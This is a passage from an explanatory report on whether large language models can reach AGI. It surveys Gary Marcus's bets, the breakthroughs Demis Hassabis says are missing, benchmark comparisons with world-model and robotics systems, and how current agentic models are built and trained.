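| Write Pulitzer-standard books | No | Yes | Not shown |
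| Write Oscar-standard screenplays | No | Yes | Not shown |
| Make Nobel-standard discoveries almost unaided | No | Yes | Disputed |

Whether AI can now do the coding task depends on how strictly one reads "reliably" and "bug-free". In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler of about 100,000 lines that could build the Linux kernel. The compiler still had known faults, and Carlini, an expert, had designed the tests that guided the agents.

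AI systems have made more progress on formal proof. In September 2025 the company Math, Inc. announced that its system Gauss had translated a proof of the strong prime number theorem into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The translation took three weeks. In early 2026 Gauss completed a formal version of Maryna Viazovska's prize-winning proof about packing spheres in eight dimensions. Mathematicians had done preparatory work for both projects. The Brundage bet now requires 20 successes out of 20 papers from different fields, but the papers must build on results already in the formal libraries.

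Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) lists Astra's reported score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4. That score shows great mathematical ability but not this skill, because the test marks final answers. Three days after Astra's launch, Marcus estimated that it might complete one or two of the ten tasks, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026).

The terms of Marcus's bet with Brundage are harder for AI to meet than those of his offer to Musk. For Brundage to win, AI must manage eight of the ten tasks, including at least one of the three that call for work at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. Marcus could therefore win against a machine that most people would call AGI. The offer to Musk required only three of five tasks, and reading novels, following films and formalising proofs would be enough. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who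 will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed forecasters giving Marcus an 83% chance of winning the Brundage bet. Forecasters on the same site gave a 96% chance that more than two of the achievements Marcus proposed would happen before 2030. By October 2025, his chance against Brundage had risen to 85.5%, according to Metaculus' *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts*.

In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus describes another bet offered to Musk, on whether AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Marcus would clearly have won. But as he explained in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, he needed only one piece of intellectual work that the best people could do and AI couldn't. The forecast was so extreme that its failure is little evidence about whether scaling works.

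### The yearly lists

Marcus published 25 predictions for 2025, 17 of them with high confidence. A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of the 17 as correct. AGI didn't arrive, no system solved more than four of the Brundage tasks, and agents were still unreliable. The score is plausible but not very informative, because many of the predictions were that an existing problem would continue. For example, he predicted that hallucinations would still "haunt" generative AI but didn't specify a rate, so he would be right whether they fell by 5% or 95%.

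For 2026, Marcus predicted that AGI would not arrive that year or the next, that household robots would be "all demo and very little product", and that work on world models and neurosymbolic AI would increase. The money AMI Labs raised fits that last prediction. He also predicted that people would look back on 2025 as the peak of the bubble.

His most recent argument is mainly about that bubble. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) wrote on 13 November 2026 that Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% in six months and that Anthropic, which had hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion, would be lucky to get $1.5 trillion. He admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. By his figures, the fall came in 2026, a year after his list for 2025 had suggested it might.

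A crash wouldn't confirm Marcus's technical claims. Many railway companies went bankrupt in the 19th century, but the trains kept running. Marcus now allows that the systems may be improving, but says they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. Even if investors agree with him, the technology they are funding might eventually lead to AGI. But if they stop paying for larger training runs, progress could slow for lack of money, which would make it harder to tell whether scaling had reached a technical limit.

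## What are the one or two breakthroughs that Hassabis says are missing?

Of the five researchers, Demis Hassabis has the mildest doubts about LLMs, and he is the only one who has run a laboratory that sells them. His best-known remark about what they lack, made on a live podcast at Davos in January 2026, is that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs" before AGI (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*). He thought it remained to be seen whether scaling up existing ideas would be enough, but said that if pushed he would probably bet against it.

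He listed continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of the context window (the text a model can process at one time), and better long-term reasoning and planning. Kahn adds learning from just a few examples. Hassabis must expect a single advance to close several of these five gaps, since he says only one or two breakthroughs are missing. This is plausible, because a model that changed permanently after one experience would have much of what is needed for continual learning, long-term memory and learning from few examples.

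On the podcast, Hassabis disagreed with LeCun's view that LLMs are a dead end. He was sure that large foundation models would be the key component of the final system, and unsure only whether they would be the whole of it. (A foundation model is a large pretrained network that developers adapt to many uses. Google's Gemini is one, and it trains on images and video as well as text.) So he rejects claim (c), that LLMs will have no part in the final system, and thinks claim (b), that LLMs with additions are not enough, is probably true.

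Hassabis's list of gaps may be too short for his own definition of AGI, which also requires inventing new scientific theories and controlling a body as well as an athlete does. He told Kantrowitz that present systems were "nowhere near" inventing such theories and that robotics was still a long way from that level of physical control. His list includes neither ability, although in an interview a year earlier he had named inventing hypotheses as a separate missing ability. Perhaps he now expects invention to follow from better learning and planning.

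### What each ability would require

An LLM can already learn from a few examples in its prompt, but it has much more trouble when the lesson has to be stored in its parameters. A network trained on the sentence "Anna's mother is Ruth" may be unable to say who Ruth's daughter is, though it answers easily when the sentence is in its prompt. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two kinds of learning in 2025 and found that models usually generalised more flexibly from the prompt. They partly remedied this by having a model work out the implications of new facts in its prompt, then training it on those implications too. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how far learning within a session has come, but playing those games didn't change its parameters.

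Continual learning means making such changes during use without damaging what the model already knows. A training step of size $\eta$ on new material changes the loss on old material by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}.$$

If the two gradients point in conflicting directions, the old loss rises and the network forgets. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in 1989. Developers avoid it in ordinary training by mixing old and new material, but doing that after every conversation would take a lot of computation. In October 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta gave a network a large table of memory slots and let each new fact change only the few slots most specific to it. After the network learned a batch of new facts, its score on an older set of questions fell by 11%. The score fell by 71% with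 a common form of further training that uses less computation, and by 89% when training could change every parameter. However, the new facts were trivia answers, and learning a job is much harder.

Hassabis thinks DeepMind's best work on continual learning was AlphaZero, which kept improving by playing against itself. A game ends with a clear result, but an assistant that learns from its users often has no such signal. Companies can also retrain a model so often that it comes close to learning continuously. In 2025, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, was using users' reactions to update its code-completion model several times a day. But every user gets the same improved model, and Hassabis also wants an assistant that gets to know its particular user.

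Memory is partly a problem of cost, because a transformer keeps a record of every token in its context window. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B stores about half a megabyte per token, or about 66 GB when its window of 128,000 tokens is full. Hassabis would rather store only what is important, as he says the brain does. Titans, a design by Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google, tries to do this with a small memory network that trains itself while the model reads. Leaving out a momentum term, its parameters $M$ change at each token $x_t$ by

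$$M_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,M_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell(M_{t-1}; x_t)$$

where $\ell$ measures how badly the memory predicted what it should have recalled, $\theta_t$ sets how strongly it learns, and $\alpha_t$ sets how much it forgets. A surprising token produces a large gradient and so leaves a stronger trace. The researchers reported that Titans could handle more than two million tokens. But surprise is an imperfect guide to importance. A random serial number is very surprising, while a user's passing mention of a deadline may not be.

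Most products use a simpler method, in which software saves notes and puts the relevant ones back into the prompt. Hassabis called Google's version, Personal Intelligence, "baby steps", because he wants experience to change the model itself. He said nobody had "cracked" this yet.

Hassabis's example of long-term planning is a person who spends four years on a degree to get a better job ten years from now. Reasoning models have produced valid plans with over a thousand steps, but only when the prompt included the rules. RL could in principle teach longer plans, but it needs outcomes to reward, and a training run can't last the ten years it would take to see one. A planner therefore needs a way to predict distant results. Hassabis regards Google's video generator, Veo, as a step towards a model of the physical world that could make such predictions, whereas LeCun thinks generating pixels is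 the wrong approach.

Hassabis is also interested in hybrids such as DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which an LLM proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. It can search for a very long time, but only where a program can score the results.

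### His changing forecast

| Date | Forecast for AGI | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Three to five years | 2028 to 2030 |
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | Late 2030 to late 2035 |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 |
| May 2026 | About 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Hassabis gave the December figure in an interview with Axios, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He gave the May forecast in a talk at Stanford, which McDowell (2026) transcribed. The latest forecast comes from a Wall Street Journal profile that Mint republished, in which he says, "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

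The Journal gives Hassabis's estimate from earlier in 2026 as three to five years. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) says that other outlets reported longer estimates and calls the exact trajectory disputed. The dates explain most of the disagreement. The longer estimates are from January and February, and 2030, give or take a year, was three to five years away in May. Some disagreement remains because Hassabis doesn't always describe his view the same way. In an interview with the podcaster Harry Stebbings, transcribed by Versolexis, he saw a "very good chance" of AGI within five years and said his view hadn't really changed over time.

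Between January and October 2026, the middle of Hassabis's range moved about four years earlier, from mid-2033 to spring 2029. The October range is close to the one he gave in January 2025, before he became more cautious.

### Does he think a breakthrough has happened?

Hassabis doesn't seem to have announced a breakthrough. At Stanford he said that no single thing had changed his outlook, but that agents and tool use had become useful that year and several developments he had expected later were coming together. He also said the leading laboratories could see what else was needed and were working on it. A month earlier, according to Tom's Guide, his list of unsolved problems still included continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency.

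In September, Hassabis, Shane Legg and James Manyika launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that in their launch essay they admit there are simple things AI can't yet do and add, "we expect those gaps to be closed soon". So Hassabis probably still thinks something is missing but now expects it sooner. Google might have found a method it hasn't disclosed, or he might have decided that long context windows and good notes are enough, but his public remarks give no particular reason to think either is true.

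AI could bring the date forward by speeding up the search for a breakthrough. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over running DeepMind from Hassabis in August, credited Google's recent progress to AI systems that help develop their successors, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. If that help is substantial, an idea that would have taken seven years to find might take three. But Kavukcuoglu was explaining the success of Google's new models, and faster work on those doesn't mean faster progress on continual learning.

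Hassabis's change of job is weaker evidence than it looks. On 5 August 2026 he became chair of DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026) quotes him as saying that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time for the big picture. But Reuters' *Google shakes up AI leadership, DeepMind CEO Hassabis new chief scientist* reports that Google's flagship model was late, that investors feared the company was falling behind, and that several senior engineers were leaving to found a start-up. Alphabet didn't say why it made the changes. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis has also acknowledged that he chose some of his more urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention.

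### Sutskever and Karpathy

Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, puts most weight on learning from few examples. In November 2025 he told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was now returning to an "age of research", with much bigger computers. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for 100 hours, also does well, and will probably have the better career, because what they learned carries over to other work. Sutskever estimated that a system that learns as well as a person would take five to twenty years. A few days later he added that scaling present methods would keep bringing improvements, but something important would still be missing.

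Andrej Karpathy had told Patel a month earlier that AGI was about a decade away. He too named continual learning as a gap, so he and Hassabis disagree mainly about how long it will take to fill. Karpathy draws on his years working on self-driving cars at Tesla. He says a demonstration that works 90% of the time comes early, and each further nine of reliability (99%, then 99.9%) takes about as much work as the one before. On this view, making continual learning dependable would take years after someone discovered a method for it, and Hassabis's estimate of two to three years leaves little time for that.

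Karpathy, who had expected agents to need a decade of work, has since revised his view of coding agents. In January 2026 he wrote that the share of his programming he did through agents had risen from about 20% in November to 80% in December. He was writing about programming, so the change doesn't necessarily imply a shorter forecast for AGI.

### What counts as a breakthrough?

Suppose Hassabis had said in 2022 that one breakthrough was missing, a way for models to think longer about harder questions. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, scores rose sharply on planning problems, and soon on Chollet's puzzles, so he could have claimed success. But the main ideas behind o1 were already public in 2022, and a critic could have said that it merely scaled them up. That January, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that large models solved more problems when the prompt led them to write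 out intermediate steps. In March, Eric Zelikman and colleagues trained a model on its own written reasoning, keeping the attempts that reached the right answer.

Reasoning models therefore count as a breakthrough if judged by the jump in ability, but hardly do if a breakthrough requires a new idea. AlphaGo is a similar case, since neural networks, RL and tree search all existed before DeepMind combined them. Hassabis makes it harder to distinguish scaling from a breakthrough by saying that scaling up "also involves innovation". If Google built a much larger Titans and it remembered a user for years, he could describe that as scaling or as the missing breakthrough.

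The choice also affects the expected wait. Counting the transformer (2017), GPT-3 (2020), ChatGPT's training on human feedback (2022) and reasoning models (2024) gives one breakthrough every two and a third years, which would put the next two in early 2027 and mid-2029. A stricter list might include only deep learning's success at recognising images (2012), the transformer and reasoning models. That gives one every six years, with the next two in about 2030 and 2036. Both lists are too short to support a forecast, and far more people work on AI now than in 2012. Taken at face value, the longer list allows two breakthroughs by Hassabis's latest date, while the stricter one puts even the first slightly after it.

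It would be easier to judge Hassabis by what AI systems can do, and he has proposed a test for AGI that measures this. Reports of the test differ. In The Free Press Journal's version, a system trained on knowledge up to 1911 has to derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In Exame's (2026), a system trained on knowledge up to 1901 has to reach Einstein's 1905 discoveries. The first version gives the system a large head start, because by 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and the principle that led him to the general theory. Both versions would require a new model trained only on old text, which is scarce. Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained small models of this kind on about 80 billion tokens, 1/250 of the 20 trillion that LeCun estimates for a typical LLM. A failure might therefore show only that the model had too little training data.

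Continual learning would be simpler to test. A company could let an assistant work in one office for six months, then compare it on new tasks with a fresh copy that had the same files and notes. If the experienced assistant did clearly better and had lost none of its older skills, it would have learned in the sense Hassabis means. If the fresh copy did just as well, good notes would be enough for that job, and at least one of the breakthroughs he says are missing might not be necessary.

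## Do the proposed successors beat language models on any shared test?

Hassabis hopes to add what language models lack, while LeCun and Sutton expect something else to overtake them. Few tests compare LLMs directly with the proposed successors, and the results so far are mixed. Systems that learned from video have beaten LLMs on tests using clips of simple physics, in Minecraft and recently on some robot tasks. In competition mathematics, general LLMs have overtaken the best specialist system.

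### Possible and impossible videos

If LeCun is right that text leaves out most of the physical world, a model that learned from video should easily beat a language model at judging whether an event is physically possible. Meta, his former employer, built a well-known test of this called *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). Psychologists find out what infants expect by showing them an impossible event, such as a ball passing through a wall, and timing how long they stare. *IntPhys 2* adapts this method to computer-generated videos. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick in the way, and either changes course or carries straight on. Each movement is possible in one setting and impossible in the other, so a model can't pass just by recognising odd movements.

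The researchers test the two kinds of model differently. They measure the error in a JEPA's predictions as the video plays and treat that error as "surprise". The JEPA passes if the impossible video in a matched pair produces the larger error. A multimodal LLM, which accepts images or video as well as text, has to classify a single video as plausible or implausible. This is harder because there is no second video for comparison. People also judged single videos.

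The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 50.

| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, held-out videos |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos (generates video) | 85.4 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | – | 53.2 |
| People | – | 92.4 |

On the newer test, V-JEPA 2 and Gemini were level, and both scored close to chance. V-JEPA 2's score corresponds to 97 correct pairs out of 172, which random guessing would match or beat about one time in 18. V-JEPA 2 had trained on over a million hours of video, but Google doesn't publish how much video or computation went into Gemini.

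V-JEPA won by more than 40 points on the original IntPhys, which has plainer scenes than IntPhys 2 and hides objects for less time, so a model has to remember less. But V-JEPA may not have used physics to get its 98%. Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, mirrored test videos left to right, turned them upside down and ran them backwards. A mirrored video is still physically possible, while the other two changes break gravity or momentum. On GRASP, a similar set of clips, V-JEPA's error rose for the changes that break physics, but on IntPhys it rose for the mirrored videos instead.

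Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, found a similar problem with V-JEPA 2. They simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a hole. In both cases, the model's average error was higher when the ball stopped than when it kept falling. A ball that fell through the solid platform therefore produced less "surprise" than one that landed on it.

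Scores also depend on how researchers get an answer out of the network. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), V-JEPA 2 scored from 41% to 78% on IntPhys 2, depending on the type of classifier trained on top of it. VideoMAE, which learns by filling in missing pixels, was only two points behind with the most favourable classifier. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found video generators about level with JEPA-type encoders, all scoring between roughly 55% and 68%. So even where video training helps, these tests give little support to LeCun's view that a model should predict representations rather than pixels.

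LLMs tend to fail by reporting what normally happens. In *From Priors to Perception*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-4o a ball that rolled past some dominoes without touching them, and it still reported that the dominoes were knocked over. On 168 pairs of videos, GPT-4o judged both videos correctly 31% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 33%, compared with 25% for random yes-or-no answers. Training accounts for some of this failure, since further training on 660 other pairs raised two small open models from about 13% to 42% and 46% without any change to their architecture.

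A combination of the two approaches has done better than either alone. In *PhysTrace*, Yoo, Jung and colleagues (2026) had a multimodal LLM describe what each moment of a video should show, given what had already happened. A second network then measured how well the video matched the description. The method picked out the impossible video in 67.2% of IntPhys 2 pairs, which is still far below human accuracy but higher than V-JEPA 2's 57.5% on nearly the same set.

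LLMs seem to be improving. *WorldPhy* (2026) compared their judgements of robot videos with people's ratings and found accuracies of 61.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 66.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 71.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right continuation of a video 69.6% of the time, compared with 80% for people and 25% for random guessing.

### Robots

Many of the best-known robot systems of the last few years are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers make them by training a multimodal LLM on recordings of robots until it produces movements instead of words. The start-up Physical Intelligence built its π0 model in 2024 from a three-billion-parameter Google network and more than 10,000 hours of robot data. In April 2025 its successor, π0.5, cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data. Google DeepMind's Gemini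 Robotics, from March 2025, is a VLA based on Gemini 2.0.

Meta's robot arm, which planned with V-JEPA 2, needed less than 62 hours of robot data, under a hundredth of what π0 used. But π0 could fold laundry, while Meta's arm moved one object at a time, guided by photographs. Meta's arm beat Octo, but Octo wasn't built on an LLM either, so the experiment can't show whether planning with a JEPA is better than using a VLA.

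Robot policies built from video generators allow a fairer comparison. Yoo and colleagues describe two. DreamZero predicts future images and actions together, and Cosmos Policy also predicts how valuable each future would be, so that it can plan. Nvidia's researchers reported in February 2026 that DreamZero generalised to new tasks and surroundings more than twice as well as leading VLAs. Cosmos Policy scored 98.5% on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate, where the best VLAs score about 97%.

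The DreamZero result is more interesting than the LIBERO one, because scores on LIBERO are already near the maximum. It suggests that a network that has learned how scenes change is a better starting point for unfamiliar movements than one that has learned to describe them. But DreamZero's developer ran the tests. The model also has 14 billion parameters, several times as many as the VLAs, so extra computation may explain part of the gap. The success is also awkward for LeCun, because DreamZero generates pixels, an approach he has argued against.

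### Minecraft

Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in September 2025, is probably the best example of a world model beating an LLM on equal terms. The researchers trained a world model on about 2,500 hours of recorded Minecraft play. An agent then practised inside that model using reinforcement learning, without playing the real game. In the real game, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long attempts and found a diamond in 0.7%.

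Finding a diamond in Minecraft takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it after learning only from recordings. OpenAI's VPT did worse, although it learned by imitating about 100 times as much video. Hafner's group also trained Gemma 3, one of Google's open multimodal models, to copy the same recordings Dreamer 4 used, and that agent did worse too. All three agents had the same screen and controls. But the Gemma agent only imitated people, while Dreamer 4 also practised, so the comparison supports Sutton's argument about experience as much as LeCun's about world models.

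An LLM agent, Voyager, had already reached the diamond stage of the game in 2023. It used GPT-4 to write small programs, and it made a diamond tool in one of three runs. That is a far higher success rate than Dreamer 4's, but Voyager received its surroundings as text and had ready-made commands for moving and digging, so it avoided most of what makes the task hard for Dreamer 4.

LLMs have overtaken the proposed successors in games small enough to describe in text or code. StochasticGoose won a preview competition for ARC-AGI-3 in summer 2025 with a score of about 13%. It was a small network, without a language model, that learned during play which actions changed the screen. By September 2026, Astra was scoring far higher on the finished test, even with the less helpful of its two harnesses. The games and scoring had changed in between, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the leading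 LLMs of 2025 could do almost nothing in games of this kind.

### Olympiad mathematics

AlphaProof, Silver and Sutton's main example in mathematics, and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 out of 42 on the problems from the July 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. People had first translated the problems into Lean, and one solution took three days, while human contestants get nine hours for all six problems.

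A year later, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each scored 35, enough for gold. They read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the contestants' time limit. The 2025 problems were different from the 2024 ones, and none of these results came with enough detail to compare how much computing the systems used. But ByteDance entered a formal system, Seed-Prover, in the 2025 competition. It scored 30 points after three days and solved a fifth problem only later.

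LLMs won this contest on speed and convenience, though a formal proof has the advantage that a computer can check it. The specialist systems also used language models, since AlphaProof started from a pretrained LLM and Seed-Prover is itself an LLM. The contest was therefore between two ways of applying RL to an LLM, and Google moved to the more general one within a year.

### Cars and household robots

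LeCun still treats everyday physical skills as the main evidence against LLMs. In October 2026, according to The Korea Times, he said that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can and that no car has reached level five autonomy. He said a teenager learns to drive in "a few hours" of practice, instead of his usual figure of 20 hours.

Self-driving has come further than that suggests. In February 2026 Alphabet's Waymo said it was giving over 400,000 driverless rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. The cars are at level four, because they drive only in areas that Waymo has prepared. They use laser sensors, detailed maps and, according to Waymo, a component trained from Gemini that interprets unusual situations. The company simulates rare events with a world model based on Genie 3. Nobody outside Waymo can say how much each part contributes, so neither side can credit its own method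 for the cars' performance.

Household robots are much further behind. When 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 humanoid, NEO, in October 2025, it planned for a remote human operator to take over chores the robot couldn't do. Physical Intelligence's results in unfamiliar homes are better evidence of autonomy, but they come from a research project, and a robot that usually manages to tidy a kitchen isn't yet reliable enough for people to leave it unsupervised.

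LeCun is right that a system can handle language very well and still be unable to load a dishwasher. This counts against the claim that today's LLMs already have every human ability, but it doesn't show that LLMs are the reason robots are slow to improve. Engineers had worked on self-driving cars and household robots for decades before ChatGPT, using hand-written rules, classical planning, reinforcement learning and the convolutional networks that LeCun pioneered. None of those methods produced a level-five car, and neither has JEPA. Robots also have problems with batteries, hands and safety that no learning method will remove.

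### Who gets the credit for a borrowed idea?

LLM developers often adopt what their critics recommend. They added reinforcement learning, which Sutton had championed, and let models try many solutions, as Chollet advised. They also train on video, which LeCun says is where common sense has to come from. Critics tend to see this as a concession, while developers see it as proof that their systems can learn whatever they lacked.

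Each side is usually half right, because the critic claimed both that the idea was necessary and that an LLM was the wrong place for it. In mathematics, adding RL to LLMs confirmed the first claim and greatly weakened the second. DeepSeek's R1-Zero needed both RL and a pretrained network, so a critic who had dismissed either was wrong.

With video, however, the borrowing hasn't clearly worked. Gemini trains on video and still did no better than 56% on IntPhys 2. That score fits LeCun's view that the learning method matters more than the data, but V-JEPA 2 used the method he prefers and got the same result, so the test neither supports nor refutes either side.

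Proposed successors also borrow from language models. To make V-JEPA 2 answer questions about videos, Assran and colleagues trained a small network to convert its representations into inputs for an LLM, then trained the combined system in stages. The scores on those questions are therefore the combined system's. If AMI Labs eventually sells a robot that takes spoken orders, the robot will very likely include a language model, and LLM developers will be able to claim credit too.

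### Are the successors underfunded?

Defenders of the alternatives can reply that the contest is unfair because nearly all the money has gone to LLMs. AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and World Labs, the three best-funded young companies mentioned so far, have raised about $3.4 billion between them. World Labs had raised $1.23 billion by February 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Why AMD is buying World Labs*. Anthropic raised $30 billion in a single round that month, nearly nine times the three companies' combined total.

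On 28 September 2026, the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy World Labs, the startup cofounded by Fei-Fei Li, for $8.2 billion (Oreskovic, *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*, 2026). AMD will pay entirely in shares and expects to complete the purchase by the end of the year if regulators approve (IT-Online, *AMD to acquire World Labs to advance AI compute*, 2026). Li will become AMD's chief scientist.

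The price of the World Labs acquisition doesn't show whether LLMs are a dead end. AMD says it wants World Labs' researchers to help it see how AI workloads are changing and design chips to suit them. Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion* notes that World Labs was already one of AMD's showcase customers, and that Nvidia had also invested in it. Both chipmakers also sell to LLM developers, so they profit whichever approach wins. World Labs generates 3D scenes, so even strong confidence in the company wouldn't imply confidence in JEPA.

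The complaint about money has some merit. Some methods give poor results until they are scaled up, as language models did for years. If investors had judged language models in 2018 by whether the models could plan a trip or prove a theorem, they would have stopped funding them.

But a billion dollars used to be enough to show promise. Microsoft invested that amount in OpenAI in July 2019, and OpenAI published GPT-3 less than a year later. The comparison is rough, because researchers cost more now and OpenAI didn't spend the whole sum on GPT-3. World models have had rich backers too. Dina notes that LeCun spent 12 years at Meta, and Google and Nvidia both build world models. Cosmos was trained on far more video than V-JEPA 2 and still did worse at controlling a robot arm, so a shortage of computation can't explain everything.

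The way results improved with size persuaded investors to pay for larger LLMs. Kaplan's scaling curves, published before GPT-3, let a company estimate how much a model would improve with ten times the computation. JEPA has no equally convincing scaling results yet. V-JEPA 2 gained very little from a much larger set of videos, and on the original IntPhys test it did worse than the older V-JEPA. AMI Labs would have a strong case for more spending if it could show a robot's success at planning rising steadily as its world model grew, even if the robot were still worse than a VLA.

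## Are the leading systems of 2026 still large language models?

The comparisons so far have counted GPT-6 Astra as a language model, and some people would dispute that. When OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, did well at planning, Kambhampati's group called it fundamentally different from earlier LLMs. Nat McAleese of OpenAI called it "just" an LLM trained with reinforcement learning, according to thezvi in *o3 oh my*. o1's success counts against the sceptics only if it is an LLM, in which case some of their predictions have failed.

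### The parts of a current system

DeepSeek publishes more about its networks than most developers do. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a transformer with 1.6 trillion parameters, which uses 49 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens, then trained separate specialist models in mathematics, coding, agent work and other areas, first on examples and then by RL. Finally, it taught a single model to imitate them all.

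OpenAI doesn't publish Astra's architecture, but it has described the training data under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, over a billion images, and over a million hours each of audio and video. Some of the data came from OpenAI's earlier models, and some from professionals who produced examples of their work. Brown University's account of LeCun's April talk includes images, video and audio among the data that LLM developers tend to ignore. That is no longer true of images, but it is partly true of video, because OpenAI used some of the video only as transcripts, captions or other text.

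OpenAI's developer page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a model that takes text and images as input and outputs text. The model has a context window of about a million tokens, and its tools include web search, a code interpreter and computer control.

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks Astra to find out why the shop sometimes charges customers twice, and attaches a screenshot. The owner is using Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, which serves as the harness.

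1. Codex builds a prompt from the request, the screenshot and a description of the available tools.
2. The network writes out some reasoning. It might guess that the shop repeats a payment request when the bank is slow to answer.
3. The network writes a command to search the shop's code. Codex runs the command and adds the result to the prompt, and the network continues from there.
4. After several rounds of this, the network writes a test that reproduces the double charge, changes the code and runs the test again. OpenAI has taught its models to use tools through RL since o3, according to OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini*.
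5. Astra needs to know whether to refund earlier customers. The launch announcement, also titled OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, says that it can ask and carry on with work that doesn't depend on the reply, but that it waits before taking consequential decisions.
6. If the job outgrows the context window, Astra keeps notes for the next one and can search the earlier windows for anything the notes left out.

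When using tools, DeepSeek's V4 also keeps its earlier reasoning after the user sends a new message. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's explanation that the previous model discarded its reasoning with each new message and had to work everything out again.

A larger job might use several agents, like the 16 copies of Claude that wrote a C compiler. One agent could repair the payment code while another checked the refunds. They would communicate through text that the harness passes between them.

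Throughout the job, the network only turns tokens and image data into more tokens, while Codex runs the commands and stores the notes. The job doesn't change the network's parameters, so Astra learns nothing lasting about the shop unless OpenAI later trains another model on the conversation.

### Where the computation goes

Until about 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training, which covers all the later stages, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Reasoning models changed the best way to divide a budget. In Epoch's rough illustration, a company spends $200 million on pretraining a model like GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With the new reinforcement learning methods, it could get the same performance from $20 million of pretraining and the same post-training budget, which would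 reduce the total from $202 million to $22 million.

Epoch, which is estimating from outside OpenAI, thinks this is why GPT-5 probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5, even though each earlier generation had used about 100 times more than the last. In its view, OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, and applying the new methods to a network as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time and testing. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch's Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

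The computation used for RL then grew quickly. OpenAI said it used ten times as much to train o3's reasoning as o1's. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports the same increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. A few developers have published enough to show RL's share of their total training computation.

| Model | Share of training computation after the base model |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 0.2% |
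| Olmo 3 32B Think (2025) | About 8% |
| Composer 1.5 (February 2026) | Over 50% |
| Composer 2.5 (May 2026) | 85% |

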